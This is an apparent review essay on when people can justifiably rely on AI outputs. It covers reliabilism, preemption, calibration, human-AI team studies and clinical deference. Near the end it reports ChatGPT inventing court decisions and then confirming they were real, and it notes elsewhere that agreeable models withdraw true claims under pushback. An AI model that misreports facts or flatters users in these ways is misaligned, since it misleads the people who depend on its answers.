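An update that improves a system on average can still have this effect. Suppose a program for reading scans improves from 90% to 92% accuracy. On 1,000 scans, it might correct 70 old mistakes and introduce 50 new ones. A radiologist who has learned to double-check its findings about the lungs but not the ribs could be worse off if most of the new mistakes involve the ribs.

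Ferrario and Hatherley want developers to keep updating their models, since an old model can become inaccurate as conditions change, but not to announce every change, since users would stop reading the announcements. They also find the European Union's AI Act too coarse for this problem. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a change of intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance. Many smaller changes would not require one, even though they could alter how much a user should rely on the system.

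They propose measuring the properties that matter in a given use, grouping the results into levels, and telling users about important changes within a level as well as changes between levels. In their simplest illustration, the top level begins at 90% accuracy. A system that fell from 97% to 91% would stay in that level even though it made three times as many mistakes.

Some earlier evidence can still be useful after an update. A hospital that has kept its test cases can run them on the new version and see which answers have changed. An ordinary chatbot user usually has no such collection and may not know that the model has changed, so she has less reason to rely on her memory of how it performed.

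### The user, the stakes and the certifier

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (*Minds and Machines*), Schmidt and Blatt (2026) think computational reliabilism is a good start but takes too little account of the people who use the systems. A user's belief comes from both the computer's output and her interpretation of it, so Schmidt and Blatt assess the reliability of the whole process. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits would be more careful. The same label can therefore lead to a justified belief in one person and an unjustified one in another.

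They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. They support this with a well-known pair of cases in which someone remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. Her memory seems good enough if being wrong would cost her a small fine, but not if it would lead to disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what she knows or only what she should do. This matters little for reliance, because either way an output needs to be better when it is used for a dangerous purpose.

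Most users cannot assess these things themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would give a central role to certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against public standards. In their example, the German research project KIARA is developing a robot that maps radiation for emergency services. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a laboratory where the contamination is not solid. A certifier would have to examine the officer's training as well as the robot.

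Certifiers would also need a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilists cannot entirely avoid the demand for transparency. This transparency is modest, because a certifier can know where errors are likely without following every calculation. Certification may be the best evidence available to a police officer, but the certifier still has to decide which cases to test and what to do after an update.

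### Neither an instrument nor an expert

People have long relied on instruments and experts they do not understand. Duede argues that what justifies this reliance does not justify relying on deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that underlies most current AI. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, and asks what justifies them.

He doesn't think a track record alone can make an AI output trustworthy. Developers often find many models that score equally well on the same test but behave differently in practice. Unusual cases can also be common enough in use that no test set captures them all. Because the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance which ones will fail.

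Duede distinguishes deep learning models from instruments such as thermometers and Geiger counters, which work through a physical process that connects them to what they measure. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't understand the optics of their telescopes, but they had good reason to think that a stable physical process produced the image, and they could find its limits by experiment. A deep learning model is a mathematical function, and no comparable process connects its output to the world.

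Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but scientists know which equations it solves and when the methods for solving them apply. They know what arithmetic a deep learning model performs, but not what general rules, if any, that arithmetic implements.

Expert testimony depends on reasons that somebody can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. She doesn't need to understand the proof, but her belief is justified only because others can evaluate it. Duede argues that even if a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them, so they can't justify believing the outputs the way a proof justifies believing a theorem.

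Duede is right that a thermometer differs from a neural network, although the comparison can be challenged because a scan also reaches a diagnostic program through a physical process. Mercury expands smoothly, so if a thermometer is accurate at 10 and 20 degrees, we have good reason to expect it to be accurate at 15. A network's success on two similar images is weaker evidence that it will succeed on a third.

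Duede's contrast between AI and experts is weaker. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how, and her colleagues may trust her mainly because she is usually right. But language models can now give arguments in words. A reader who follows such an argument and finds it sound has the reasons she needs, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. In doing so, she has checked the output, which Duede already allows.

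He concludes that deep learning requires a new way to justify believing that a model is reliable, perhaps by experimenting on the models themselves. Grote and colleagues observe that he leaves this largely undeveloped, apart from hoping for better tools for interpreting models. His argument shows why track records need support from knowledge of how a model might fail, but not that track records are worthless.

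### Strange errors

A strange error is a mistake that no person would make. In an example from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference. A network that had recognised the panda in the original classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can cause similar mistakes.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and thought that even a rare one should undermine confidence in Roger's other answers. Durán (2025) reports the term and answers this challenge in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

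A good average is weaker evidence when strange errors are possible, because people can no longer judge the risk by how hard a case looks. Suppose an expert and a program each make ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, of which 900 look easy and 100 look hard. All the expert's mistakes are in hard cases, so she is right in every easy case and 90% of the hard ones. The program makes nine mistakes in easy cases and one in a hard case, so it is right 99% of the time in both groups. Although the averages are equal, people have better reason to rely on the expert for an easy case and on the program for a hard one.

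An average error rate also gives a harmless slip and a catastrophic mistake the same weight. Reliabilists can deal with this by setting a separate, stricter limit for grave errors. But showing that grave errors are rare takes a very large test, and people can't design a test for strange errors if they can't predict what those errors will look like.

Some strange errors are easy to catch. A person who sees a picture of a cube labelled "hippopotamus" will ignore the label, whereas an automatic system might act on it. Other errors don't look strange to someone who sees only the output. A doctor who reads only the diagnosis "meningitis" cannot tell that the scan showed a brain tumour, and an invented reference can look exactly like a real one.

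### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that chatbots and similar systems are usually accurate but argues that people should still not trust them as sources of information. His main argument is about safety in a technical sense, where an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur.

1. Relying on something to produce an outcome is appropriate only if the outcome is safe.
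2. Generative AI could easily give false answers, even though most of its answers are true.
3. So relying on generative AI alone for information is not appropriate, and it is untrustworthy.
4. Knowledge also requires safety, so a person cannot come to know something merely by trusting generative AI.

Pritchard supports the first premise with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, yet nobody should trust it. He thinks this is why parachutists carry a second parachute.

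The example is persuasive partly because a 1% chance of death is far too high. We can separate safety from the failure rate by comparing two parachutes. One nearly fails on every jump but actually fails once in a million. The other comes from a factory where one parachute in 100 has a hidden defect and the rest open without difficulty. A jumper who can't inspect them should choose the first. Pritchard could reply that neither is safe, because the jumper might easily have picked a defective one from the factory. But then her choice depends on the failure rates rather than on safety. Carrying a second parachute also reduces the failure rate, so the practice doesn't show that people care about safety separately.

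Safety is more plausible as a condition on knowledge. Suppose someone believes that her lottery ticket has lost because the odds against it were ten million to one. She is almost certainly right, but Pritchard denies that she knows it, since a slightly different fall of the balls would have made her wrong. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, even if newspapers misprint results more than once in ten million times. This supports step 4 better than step 1. The shop that lets an imperfect system label its stock can sensibly rely on it without knowing that any one label is right.

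Pritchard's evidence for the second premise is that generative AI invents facts and sources, and usually withdraws them as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign of "epistemic indifference", a term he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. On this view, the systems usually produce true answers because developers trained them to imitate experts, but accuracy is not their standard for a good answer, so they easily produce false ones too.

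Invented answers show only that some outputs are unsafe. A model might name the capital of France correctly however a user words the question, yet give a different reference each time she asks for an article on an obscure subject. The answer about France doesn't seem like one that could easily have been wrong. "Generative AI" is therefore too broad a class to judge as a whole, just as "medical questions" was for the parent. A model's readiness to withdraw a claim also isn't good evidence of indifference to truth, because a model trained to be agreeable might withdraw a true claim just as readily.

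Pritchard also claims that generative AI does not understand what it produces, and he uses this claim in a separate argument about trust between persons. He argues that a trustworthy informant must believe what she tells people, and that something that understands nothing cannot believe anything, so generative AI is not a candidate for this kind of trust. He says there is a general consensus that generative AI lacks understanding, though he acknowledges some dissent.

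His reasons for the claim are not conclusive. He says that the systems only mimic human thought, and points out that tiny changes to an image can produce a completely wrong description. This shows that the systems process images differently from people, but they might still understand some things. AI systems have also proved theorems that no person had proved, so there was no human proof for them to copy.

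The safety argument does not need the claim. A thermometer does not understand or care about the truth, but a good one is a safe source of information about temperature. Safety depends on whether the process that produced the output could easily have produced a false one.

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. A check supplies the missing safety only if it would very probably have exposed a mistake. Someone who looks up a quotation in its source book is unlikely to miss a wrong word, but someone who skims a 40-page report can easily miss several errors. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a check catches 95% of the wrong ones, about one will get through. That rate may be acceptable, but Pritchard's standard also depends on whether the check could easily have missed the error in a particular case.

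A person who verifies every AI output relies on her own checks to know whether it is true, though the AI still saves her the work of finding the answer. But she doesn't always have to do the checking herself. Newspaper readers can know the lottery result because the staff take care to print it correctly. An AI service could compare each quotation with its source before showing it to a user. If the comparison is thorough and the user has good reason to think it takes place, she can know that the quotation is accurate without looking it up, even though the model alone could easily have got it wrong.

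## How much weight should a trustworthy output have against one's own judgement?

A person can have good reason to think an AI's output is correct and still disagree with it. Suppose a doctor looks at a mole and thinks it is harmless, but a program with a good record classifies it as cancer. She could drop her own view and accept the program's classification, or treat it as evidence alongside what she saw. Philosophers debated this choice about human experts before they debated it about AI.

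### Preemption and the total evidence view

Preemption is letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons instead of adding to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities, and Lange formulates a version for AI. On Lange's version, if a program classifies a mole as cancerous, the doctor should believe the diagnosis on that basis and no longer count what she noticed about the mole's shape and colour as evidence for or against it.

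The main case for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Zagzebski. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always following it, because each time you let your own reasons override its answer, you replace a better guess with a worse one. The argument is especially persuasive for someone who knows nothing about the subject, because she has no reasons of her own to set aside.

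On the total evidence view, a person should weigh an authority's verdict together with her own reasons. A doctor, for example, may give the verdict a great deal of weight, but she should still consider what she saw herself. Lange prefers this view and makes three objections to preemption, each of which is supposed to apply more strongly to AI than to human experts.

Preemption, the view that people should set aside their own reasons when they defer to an authority, faces three objections. First, authorities sometimes miss things that a non-expert knows, and users may wrongly assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account. Second, preemption can trap people with a bad authority, because they set aside the reasons that might have exposed it. Third, a doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained answer has only the program's record to support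 her belief.

The objection about missed information is the most serious, because it describes cases where preemption makes people less accurate. Being trapped by a bad source is a danger on either view, since someone who trusts the source will also give it too much weight when she weighs it against her own judgement. The loss of reasons affects understanding more than accuracy. A doctor could also remember what she saw and write it in the patient's notes without letting it change her belief.

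Lange's own rule is that a user should defer to an AI authority unless at least one of four conditions holds.

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, as when a program tested on adults classifies a mole on a baby.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The doctor might know, for example, that the patient burned that patch of skin a week ago.

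This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the conditions holds, the user adopts the AI's answer and gives no weight to the mere fact that she would have answered differently. A defender of preemption could also accept the first two conditions, since they are reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question. The two views differ most over the fourth condition, which is also the hardest to apply because a user of an opaque system often can't tell what the system took into account.

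### A doctor, an AI and two possible answers

Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, which are equally likely beforehand. An AI identifies the right one 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. In 1,000 such cases, both are right in 630 and both are wrong in 30. They therefore agree in 660 cases, and their shared answer is right in about 95% of them. They disagree in the other 340. The AI is right in 270 of those, or about 79%, and the doctor is right in 70.

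Multiplying odds gives the same result. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the doctor's are 7 to 3. If they agree, the odds for their answer are 9 × (7/3), or 21 to 1. If they disagree, the odds for the AI's answer are 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 3.9 to 1.

The doctor's own view should affect how confident she is but not which answer she chooses. If she always follows the AI, she is right in 900 cases, and no rule that uses only the two answers can do better. If she instead chooses her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, she is right in only 850. The track-record argument is correct to that extent.

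But a doctor who literally replaced her reasons with the AI's verdict would be 90% confident every time, when she should be 95% confident if she and the AI agree and 79% if they disagree. This matters if she can do something besides choose an answer. Suppose a further test is worth doing only when the chance of error is above 15%. Under preemption, she would never order it. If she considered her own view, she would order it in the 340 cases where she and the AI disagree, which include 70 of the AI's 100 mistakes.

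The doctor might instead ask a colleague. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that a second physician should settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI. If the colleague is also right 70% of the time, makes independent errors and sides with the doctor, the AI is still right about 62% of the time. Three such doctors would have to agree before their answer was more likely to be right than the AI's, and real doctors with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes.

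A doctor can reasonably overrule the AI if she knows which cases she is good at. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 cases she recognises something distinctive and is right 95% of the time, while the AI is right 90% of the time. If she overrules it in those cases, she corrects 9.5 of its mistakes on average and introduces 4.5 of her own, so the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 905. But if she is right only 80% of the time when she feels this sure, the number falls to 890. Lange's fourth condition therefore helps only people who can distinguish having a good reason from merely feeling sure.

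If a doctor and an AI look at the same blurred scan, their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the table, their accuracy stays at 70% and 90%, but how often both are wrong varies.

| Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | Answer is right when they agree | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 60 | 92% | 86% |
| 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 88% | 100% |

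When both are wrong in 75 cases, the doctor agrees with the AI three-quarters of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so her agreement is no evidence that the AI is right. When both are wrong in 100 cases, she makes every mistake the AI makes and 200 more, so she is the one who is wrong whenever they disagree. The AI's answer is still the better choice in every row, but a doctor who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent will be too reassured by agreement and too worried by disagreement.

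### Does adding a person help?

The doctor in the example knows both accuracy rates and can do the arithmetic. Experiments show how people perform without these advantages. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, with 370 measurements of how people, AI systems and combinations of the two performed. It expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

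People with AI did better on average than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (effect size 0.23). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. On the researchers' measures, it would therefore have been better on average to leave the whole task to whichever of them performed better alone.

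The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others, who gave people equally accurate AI systems for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
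| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people had always followed the more accurate source, they would have scored 73% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. They scored lower than that on the reviews but higher on the birds, where they could apparently often tell whether to believe themselves or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

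The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse by 0.27 than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. The creation figure comes from only 34 measurements and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

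Few of these experiments used chatbots, which became widely available only near the end of the period. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In the latest run, which covers 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 measurements contribute to the second figure, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. That comparison is also slightly too demanding, because the higher of two scores in each experiment is partly luck. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

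People and AI together did better in the 2026 analysis when they handled different parts of the task. The Swedish mammography trial divided the work this way: a program decided how many radiologists read each scan. With this kind of division, people less often have to weigh their own judgement against the AI's.

People may also do badly because experiments give them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants in any condition were told whether their answers were right. The typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, without practice. In studies that gave people explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With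 both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although this estimate is uncertain and rests on 24 measurements. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the result. Still, people who never find out which disagreements they were right about can hardly learn when to overrule an AI.

### Too little weight and too much

The most detailed study of how experts weigh an AI's output is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the assessments with the averaged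 opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but became no more accurate on average. They improved when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made them more accurate.

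Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray. To see why the second is a mistake, suppose a disease is present in half of all cases. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 60%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 60%. She has learned almost nothing new, but if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own to 69%.

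In the researchers' model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight only benefits less from its help, but one who ignores the overlap between its information and her own can do worse than if she had never seen its estimate. They calculate that unless radiologists learn to combine the information correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

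This finding gives preemption some practical support. An ideal reasoner can only gain from weighing all the evidence, but a person who weighs it badly might do better by following one source completely. The finding does not support following the AI in every case, because the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, the AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistically ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist scored 0.88.

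In an experiment Alex Moehring described in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*), fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% probability of being true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, mainly because they overestimated their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own information about right but underestimated the AI's.

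Other people defer too much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The teachers could work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

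When the grade was too lenient, labelling it as coming from an AI or a colleague made no detectable difference. When it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The researchers' regression estimates the label's effect at 0.3 points, or 22%. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

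Teachers gave grades far from the fair one even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, so most of the error had nothing to do with AI. The exercise was also imaginary, and teachers might take more care with a real student. But they had everything they needed to work out the answer, so they should have given the suggested grade no weight, whoever it came from. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to how teachers rated the AI's ability and responsibility, which is puzzling because teachers on average rated the AI lower than a colleague.

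The kind of mistake an AI makes does not always affect how readily people follow it. In experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no sign that participants followed an AI more readily when it made false alarms than when it missed cases. It did find that participants adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned about possible errors. A general warning might have helped the teachers, but it could make radiologists and fact-checkers discount good advice even more.

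### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

When a person and an AI together make fewer errors than either makes alone, as with the birds, researchers call this complementarity. Many treat it as the goal of designing such teams. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that a history of complementarity is better understood as one piece of evidence that a team works together reliably. They extend computational reliabilism from programs to teams, so that a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if the way they work together is reliable.

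They do not think complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is necessary or sufficient for justified reliance. No team can beat an AI that never makes a mistake, but a doctor who always follows that AI is perfectly reliable. If a person is right 52% of the time, a program 55%, and the two together 60%, they achieve complementarity, but nobody should rely on them for a diagnosis. A team can also do better on average but worse for a particular group of patients, or improve slightly while making consultations much longer.

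A patient might reply that she only needs to know how often the team is right, not how well the doctor or the AI would have done alone. Complementarity is more useful to the hospital. If the team regularly outperforms the AI, the doctor must be correcting some of its mistakes, which is a reason to keep the doctor involved. But the hospital can establish this only by recording what the doctor and the AI would each have answered alone and later checking who was right. Even then, the doctor can't tell from past complementarity whether to overrule the AI in a particular case.

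### When "may rely" becomes "must rely"

Bjerring and Busch claim that doctors would be obliged to follow a future AI that really was better than them, and they support this by comparing the AI to a specialist. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading such scans, because the expert knows more and is right more often. If an AI is better than the expert in both respects, the expert should adopt its verdict for the same reason.

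Bjerring and Busch think the obligation conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. In their example, a network that is more accurate than any doctor calculates that a patient called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, nobody can tell her. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the hormonal treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain the ranking, so Bjerring and Busch doubt that Mary can make an informed choice.

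The philosopher Alex London has pointed out that doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can at least say who took part in a drug's trials and how they fared, whereas a network's output may depend on hundreds of variables that form no pattern a person could understand. But the doctor could give Mary similar information about the network, such as which patients the developers tested it on and how often it was right. That wouldn't tell her why her own risk is high, but trial results don't tell a patient why a drug works either.

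The obligation is also narrower than the example suggests. The doctor must accept the network's estimate of how likely each treatment is to succeed, but Mary doesn't have to choose the treatment with the highest chance of success. Bjerring and Busch accept that a patient's values can justify an alternative. She does lose an explanation, and how much that matters probably depends on how much better the network is. If following it saved ten more patients in every 100, many people would do without the explanation, but they might not if it saved one more in 1,000.

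Pozzi and colleagues doubt that such disagreements always have one right answer. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while her doctor recommends no treatment and close monitoring. The medical evidence is mixed, and the patient is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience. A 90% success rate is meaningful when the task is to identify which of two illnesses a patient has, but its meaning is much less clear when a recommendation has to weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor should first work out what she and the AI disagree about, and that the disagreement may be useful if it exposes a real uncertainty.

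Lawyers disagree about whether the law will require doctors to use AI systems that outperform them. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, predicts that existing malpractice law will make machine diagnosis the standard of care once researchers have shown that it is better. A doctor who doesn't use it could then be liable for the resulting harm.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a duty to adopt or follow a statistically superior AI arises only if an institution has endorsed it and doctors have enough information to judge whether it suits the patient in front of them. Berz separates what doctors can learn about a system before a hospital introduces it from how well they can interpret its outputs once it is in use. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the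 way courts treat statistics about causes. A doctor usually can't tell from a success rate alone how likely the system is to cause harm when she uses it.

Berz worries that a better average can hide systematic harm to a minority. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 873 of 900 patients from a majority group and 60 of 100 from a minority, while doctors correctly diagnose 810 and 85. The AI is better overall, by 933 to 895, but if doctors were obliged to follow it, 25 more minority patients would be misdiagnosed. Doctors could avoid this by following the AI only for majority patients, but they would need to know the results for each group, not just the totals.

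This is a good argument against a duty to follow every AI that does better on average, but a weaker one against a duty to find out more about such an AI. If a duty arises only after an institution has endorsed a system, a hospital might avoid that duty by never assessing a program that would have saved lives. Berz notes that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information within its control. That could help a patient whose hospital kept poor records of the AI it used, but it would not obviously help a patient whose hospital never tried the AI.

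## Can an AI system tell its users when to rely on it?

An AI's doubtful answers often look like its good ones, which makes it harder for a doctor who disagrees with the AI to decide whose judgment to follow. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions in the same confident prose and gets 950 right. A user who knows this record has reason to be 95% confident in each answer. If she needs to be 98% confident before acting, she isn't justified in acting on any of them, even though most are correct.

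She could check 100 answers at random, but she would find only about five of the 50 mistakes. Now suppose the chatbot marks 100 answers as uncertain, and these include 40 of the mistakes. If she checks those 100, she finds all 40, and 890 of the other 900 answers (about 99%) are right. The chatbot is no more accurate than before, but she can now act on those 900 answers without checking them.

The philosopher Edward Craig made a similar point about people in 1990. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, he held that a good informant must be competent and also give some detectable sign that others can use to judge whether to rely on her.

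### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second should be right. These counts vary by chance, so 86 right answers out of 100 wouldn't show that a system claiming 90% is overconfident, but 70 would.

A system that is well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated on one kind of question. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 800 are about history and 200 about drug doses. It gets 760 of the history answers right (95%) and 140 of the drug answers (70%). That makes 900 correct answers in total, as the stated confidence implies. But a nurse who asks only about doses will get three times as many wrong answers as she expects.

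A user can also be well calibrated. *From Process to Evidence* describes a lawyer this way when her confidence in a tool matches what it can do, and argues that this requires evidence about the particular tool and task. The nurse might reach the right level of confidence without the system's help if someone showed her the results for drug doses.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. A system that is right 90% of the time and labels every answer "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. A more informative system with the same overall accuracy might label 700 of 1,000 answers "99%" and the other 300 "69%", with both labels accurate.

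Suppose that checking an answer costs $5 and always exposes a mistake, while acting on a wrong answer costs $100. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. The table shows what happens to a user who follows this rule and assumes the labels are accurate.

| Labels on 1,000 answers | Answers checked | Mistakes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" on all, accurate | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
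| "99%" on 700 and "69%" on 300, both accurate | 300 | 7 | 2,200 |
| Same labels, but only 90% of the 700 are right | 300 | 70 | 8,500 |

Informative labels save her more than half the cost if they are accurate. If the high labels are inflated, she would do better to ignore all the labels and check everything.

### Is communicating reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) that an AI system that communicates its reliability well doesn't also need to be morally trustworthy. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment by how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a certain threshold; otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate, using the score as one piece of information.

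On their account, trusting someone morally means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that current AI can't be trustworthy in this sense because it can follow rules but can't recognise or feel the moral reasons behind them. They also argue that moral trustworthiness wouldn't help the screener. Even if a perfectly moral person produced the score, the screener wouldn't know whether it was accurate, because a person can have good intentions without knowing which facts about a family predict harm to a child.

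Dorsch and Deroy accept that moral trust is useful when there is no track record. For example, someone might let her partner cut her hair for the first time because she trusts him to be careful and do his best. They think the programs they discuss need not lack a track record, because developers train them on cases with known answers and can therefore test them.

One proposal is to add a confidence score to the screening tool, so that the screener could distinguish an 18 out of 20 given with 80% confidence from one given with 20%. The confidence score could come with an explanation, for example that a parent has recently faced drug charges and that confidence would be much lower without them. In experiments cited in support of the proposal, such scores helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI.

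Some of the scores Dorsch and Deroy recommend can't help users decide when to rely on an output. One is the F1-score, which combines a classifier's precision (how many of the cases it flags are real) with its recall (how many of the real cases it flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% give an F1-score of 0.72. That number measures performance on a whole test set, so it is the same for every family and can't help the screener decide which scores to doubt. It also differs from the chance that a flagged case is real, which is 90% here. Probability estimates for individual cases, which they also mention, suit their purpose better.

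Even then, the screener may know something the tool doesn't account for. For example, the tool tends to raise its score as allegations accumulate, even if they come from parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other.

The argument is harder to extend to chatbots. People ask them for so many different things that a user, like the person getting the haircut, often has no track record to consult for the task at hand. She may then want something like honesty from the chatbot. Dorsch and Deroy could reply that she needs accurate reports of its limits, and that developers can test their accuracy without knowing whether the chatbot has any motives. That seems right, but developers would then have to test those reports separately from the chatbot's answers.

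### Conditions for relying on a particular output

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* sets out three conditions for relying on a particular output of a generative system in high-stakes work.

- Epistemic humility requires the system to communicate its limits in a way the user can act on, and to go on doing so when she asks for confirmation.
- Epistemic access requires that the user can inspect the evidence for a claim, find out why the system selected it, and challenge the output.
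- Resistance to epistemic injustice requires the system not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

The framework also assumes the system is accurate. It treats all three conditions as necessary, so doing very well on one can't make up for failing another.

A chatbot can fail to signal that its output is unreliable, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. This is a poor check if a chatbot confirms invented citations almost as often as real ones. For example, if 100 of 1,000 citations are invented, and the chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones, it confirms 945 in all, of which 90 are invented. A confirmed citation then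 has a 9.5% chance of being invented, compared with 10% before the check.

Links to sources don't always show users whether they can rely on an answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* describes a study published in 2025 in which Magesh and colleagues found that three commercial legal research tools included invented or unsupported material in their answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited a real decision that didn't support the claim, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the decision.

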